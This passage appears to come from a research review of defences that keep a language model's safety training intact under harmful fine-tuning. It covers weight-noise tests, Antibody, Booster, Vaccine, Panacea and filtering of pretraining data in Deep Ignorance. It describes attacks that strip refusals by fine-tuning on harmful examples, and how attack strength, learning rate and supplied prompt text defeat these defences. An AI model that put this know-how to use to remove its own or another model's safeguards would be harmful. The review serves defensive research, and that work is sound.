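| Gaussian weight noise | 12.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Gaussian activation noise | 15.3% | 14.4% | 16.7% | 15.7% |

The clearest gain was under 4-bit rounding of the weights, where the score fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. Judging by the scores, the test probably used 300 requests, so the difference is only seven answers. The score did not change under Gaussian weight noise, the disturbance most like the one used in the refinement.

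A second version refined only the layers where disturbances damaged safety most. Its rate of harmful answers under weight noise fell from 12.0% to 10.7%. But the rate was also 10.7% when the researchers chose the layers by either of two unrelated methods. So the gain may come from something all three versions share, such as the lower-precision format they were saved in, rather than from making the sensitive layers more robust.

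This is a weak test of smoothing because ten imprecise steps barely changed the model, whose perplexity on ordinary text went from 9.4069 to 9.4067. GO ran for 300,000 steps with full gradients, so it could reshape the loss far more. *Aligned but Fragile* also did not include harmful fine-tuning, so it does not show whether a longer smoothing stage would make refusals harder to remove.

The same experiments show that a noise test can easily mislead. Rounding both the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232, so it was producing gibberish. The classifier rated none of its answers harmful, while the refusal-phrase measure counted all of them as safety failures. A safety basin can therefore appear to end in total safety or total compliance, depending on the measure, when the model has actually stopped working.

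### Perturbing the weights along harmful gradients

Developers can replace random directions with the one an attacker would take. *Antibody* does this during safety training by measuring how much the loss on harmful examples could fall within a short distance ρ of the current weights:

L_harm(θ) − minimum of L_harm(φ) over all φ with ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ.

The program estimates the minimum by taking one step of length ρ down the gradient of the harmful loss, as an attacker would. Training then reduces the difference between the two losses and also teaches the model to refuse. If training succeeds, the harmful loss stays high and nearly flat around the released weights.

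*Antibody* tested flattening the harmful loss as a defence for Llama-2-7B, which was then fine-tuned for 20 epochs on a mixture of 800 school mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples. After fine-tuning, 23.9% of the model's answers to 699 harmful prompts were harmful without the defence, compared with 13.0% with it. The defended model also solved more of the mathematics problems (16.0% compared with 10.9%), so the defence did not reduce its ability to learn the mathematics task.

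Two further measures reduced the harmful share to 1.2%. During fine-tuning, the provider gives less weight to examples whose answers have a low probability under the model compared with a refusal. Safety training also teaches the model to refuse after a simulated harmful step, which keeps the example weights reliable for longer. However, an attacker who has downloaded the model can train without the reweighting. For a model with public weights, the 13.0% result is therefore a better guide than the 1.2% to what flatness alone might achieve.

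Even this protection depends on the attack being short. When its strength is constant, Antibody's flattening step is the same as Booster, an earlier defence. The experimenters tested Booster with increasing amounts of data, keeping 20% of the examples harmful.

| Fine-tuning examples | Harmful examples among them | Harmful answers with Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 9.1% |
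| 1,500 | 300 | 31.8% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 39.5% |
| 2,500 | 500 | 44.5% |

The full Antibody defence lasted longer, keeping harmful answers below 10% through 100 epochs on the mathematics mixture. But it began to fail when the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combined Booster with Vaccine, a defence that disturbs the outputs of a model's attention layers in the direction that raises the safety loss most. The attack was one epoch of fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples and no harmless ones. Before the attack, all the defended models refused every test prompt. After it, the model trained with Booster alone refused 50%, the one with Vaccine alone 30%, and the one with both 20%. The model with both had the lowest score from an automated content filter, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine.

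These differences are much too uncertain to rank the defences. The test used only ten prompts, and a second run of the combined defence refused 40% instead of 20%. If Booster and the combination were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 50% to 20% about a third of the time. The test also had no undefended model for comparison. The safest reading is that one pass through 500 harmful examples removed at least half of the refusals despite defences designed for this attack.

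Antibody flattens the loss on harmful data where that loss is high, so that harmful training has no gradient to follow. Pretraining noise (GO) instead flattens the loss on web text near a minimum, where the model already predicts the text well. Web text includes some harmful material, so GO might make the model's knowledge of that material more durable.

### Is a flat harmful loss the right target?

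Some researchers have tried to give the harmful loss uneven curvature instead of making it flat. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) aims for a large condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The largest curvature limits the learning rate, so the weights then move slowly in gently curved directions.

The paper analyses a very simple case where the attacker trains a linear classifier on top of a fixed linear network. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) points out that the condition number alone is not enough, even in theory, because large gradients can still let the harmful loss fall quickly.

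For example, the loss ½·(1000·a² + b²) has a condition number of 1,000 and equals 500.5 at a = b = 1. From there, one step with a learning rate of 0.001 moves a to zero and leaves b almost unchanged, so the loss drops to about 0.5. That step removes 99.9% of the loss, so an attacker may not care that removing the rest will take hundreds more.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* therefore adds a second aim, a plateau around the released weights where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. It assumes that the attacker can choose the learning rate but has a limited training budget, and reports better resistance for both fine-tuning services and models with public weights. This result supports the idea behind Antibody but gives little support for plain pretraining noise. There is no reason to expect noise to create a plateau in the harmful loss, and by reducing the largest curvatures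 it may lower the condition number, which would help the attacker.

### Adding noise after the attack

In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested how well earlier defences last. After safety training Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, Representation Noising or no special defence, they fine-tuned it on data that was 10% harmful. The defended models became harmful more slowly than the undefended one, but all became more harmful as fine-tuning continued. Raising the share of harmful data had a similar effect.

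| Defence | 5% harmful data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 45.8% | 67.0% |
| Vaccine | 15.6% | 25.4% | 55.2% |
| Representation Noising | 22.2% | 32.0% | 54.0% |
| Booster | 21.0% | 42.3% | 69.3% |
| Panacea | 9.9% | 20.1% | 34.8% |

The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the model gave 69.3% harmful answers with Booster, slightly more than with no defence. In Antibody's experiment with the same model, mathematics task and proportions, it gave 9.1% with Booster.

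The attacks differed in seemingly minor ways. *Panacea* used twice the learning rate, and its smaller batches gave about 2,000 updates instead of 1,250. The two studies also used different selections of harmful data, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the training settings. But the undefended model was much more harmful in *Panacea*, at 67.0% compared with 23.9%, so the attack there was clearly stronger. So a defence that looks excellent under one attack may be useless under another that takes hardly any more effort.

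Wang and colleagues then tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights after the harmful fine-tuning. The model gave fewer harmful answers, and stronger noise reduced them further. But the noise also damaged the mathematics skill that the user had trained the model for. At the strongest setting, 0.1, the model solved 0.7% of the problems, compared with about 16% without noise.

The noise may have disrupted the newly learned harmful behaviour and let the older refusals return, or it could have reduced harmful answers by leaving the model unable to write coherent text. The collapse in mathematics performance suggests that incoherence accounts for much of the effect at high noise levels. Similarly, the classifier found no harmful answers from the broken Qwen model. Counting explicit refusals and testing whether the answers make sense would help separate the two explanations.

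The full method replaces the random noise with a step in the direction that raises the harmful loss most. In the experiment with 10% harmful data, adding this step reduced harmful answers from 44.3% to 20.1%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 16.0% to 16.7%, which avoided the large drop in accuracy that random noise caused.

Pretraining with noise might make the random version more practical, since the model's useful skills would survive stronger noise, but its harmful behaviour might survive too. The approach also works only for a company that controls the model after fine-tuning.

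### Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining

The most durable defence in these tests changes the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone build a weapon. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two suspicious terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

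To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but less hazardous biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about as well on general knowledge.

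They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing topics. The fine-tuning covered the documents twice, using 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still had less of the dangerous knowledge than models protected after pretraining. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

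Circuit breaking is a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. It worked well before fine-tuning, but even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it. Training the filtered models on the same articles did not give them dangerous knowledge, because they had never learned it and the articles did not teach it.

Filtering therefore meets the stability and resistance conditions unusually well. O'Brien and colleagues still caution that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, so the attacker's main difficulty may be getting good data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and data on real weapons would be harder to collect.

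The protection also disappears when an attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models could use the abstract about as well as the unfiltered model could. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

Not all pretraining changes last this well. The same researchers tried adding false biology documents to the final phase of pretraining, hoping that false beliefs would be even harder to correct than missing knowledge is to restore. The false documents brought no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The scores may have risen because the documents familiarised the models with biology in general, which helped them guess.

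### Missing knowledge and flat weights

If harmful information is filtered out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to find that information and train the model on it. Adding noise while pretraining on ordinary text doesn't remove the information, so the attacker only has to fine-tune the model to reveal it. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests.

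O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that even filtering does little for refusals. They tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, but a general tendency, such as refusing requests, complying with them or writing insults, does not depend on precise facts, so a model can acquire it from a little fine-tuning.

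*Deep Ignorance* shows that an intervention in pretraining can still have an effect after thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, so pretraining noise can't be ruled out just because it comes early. But the effect lasted because the attacker had to teach the model information it was missing, and flattening the loss doesn't remove information.

A developer could use filtering and noise together. The filter would keep dangerous facts out, and the noise might help the model retain its other skills when honest users fine-tune it, though attackers would benefit from this too.
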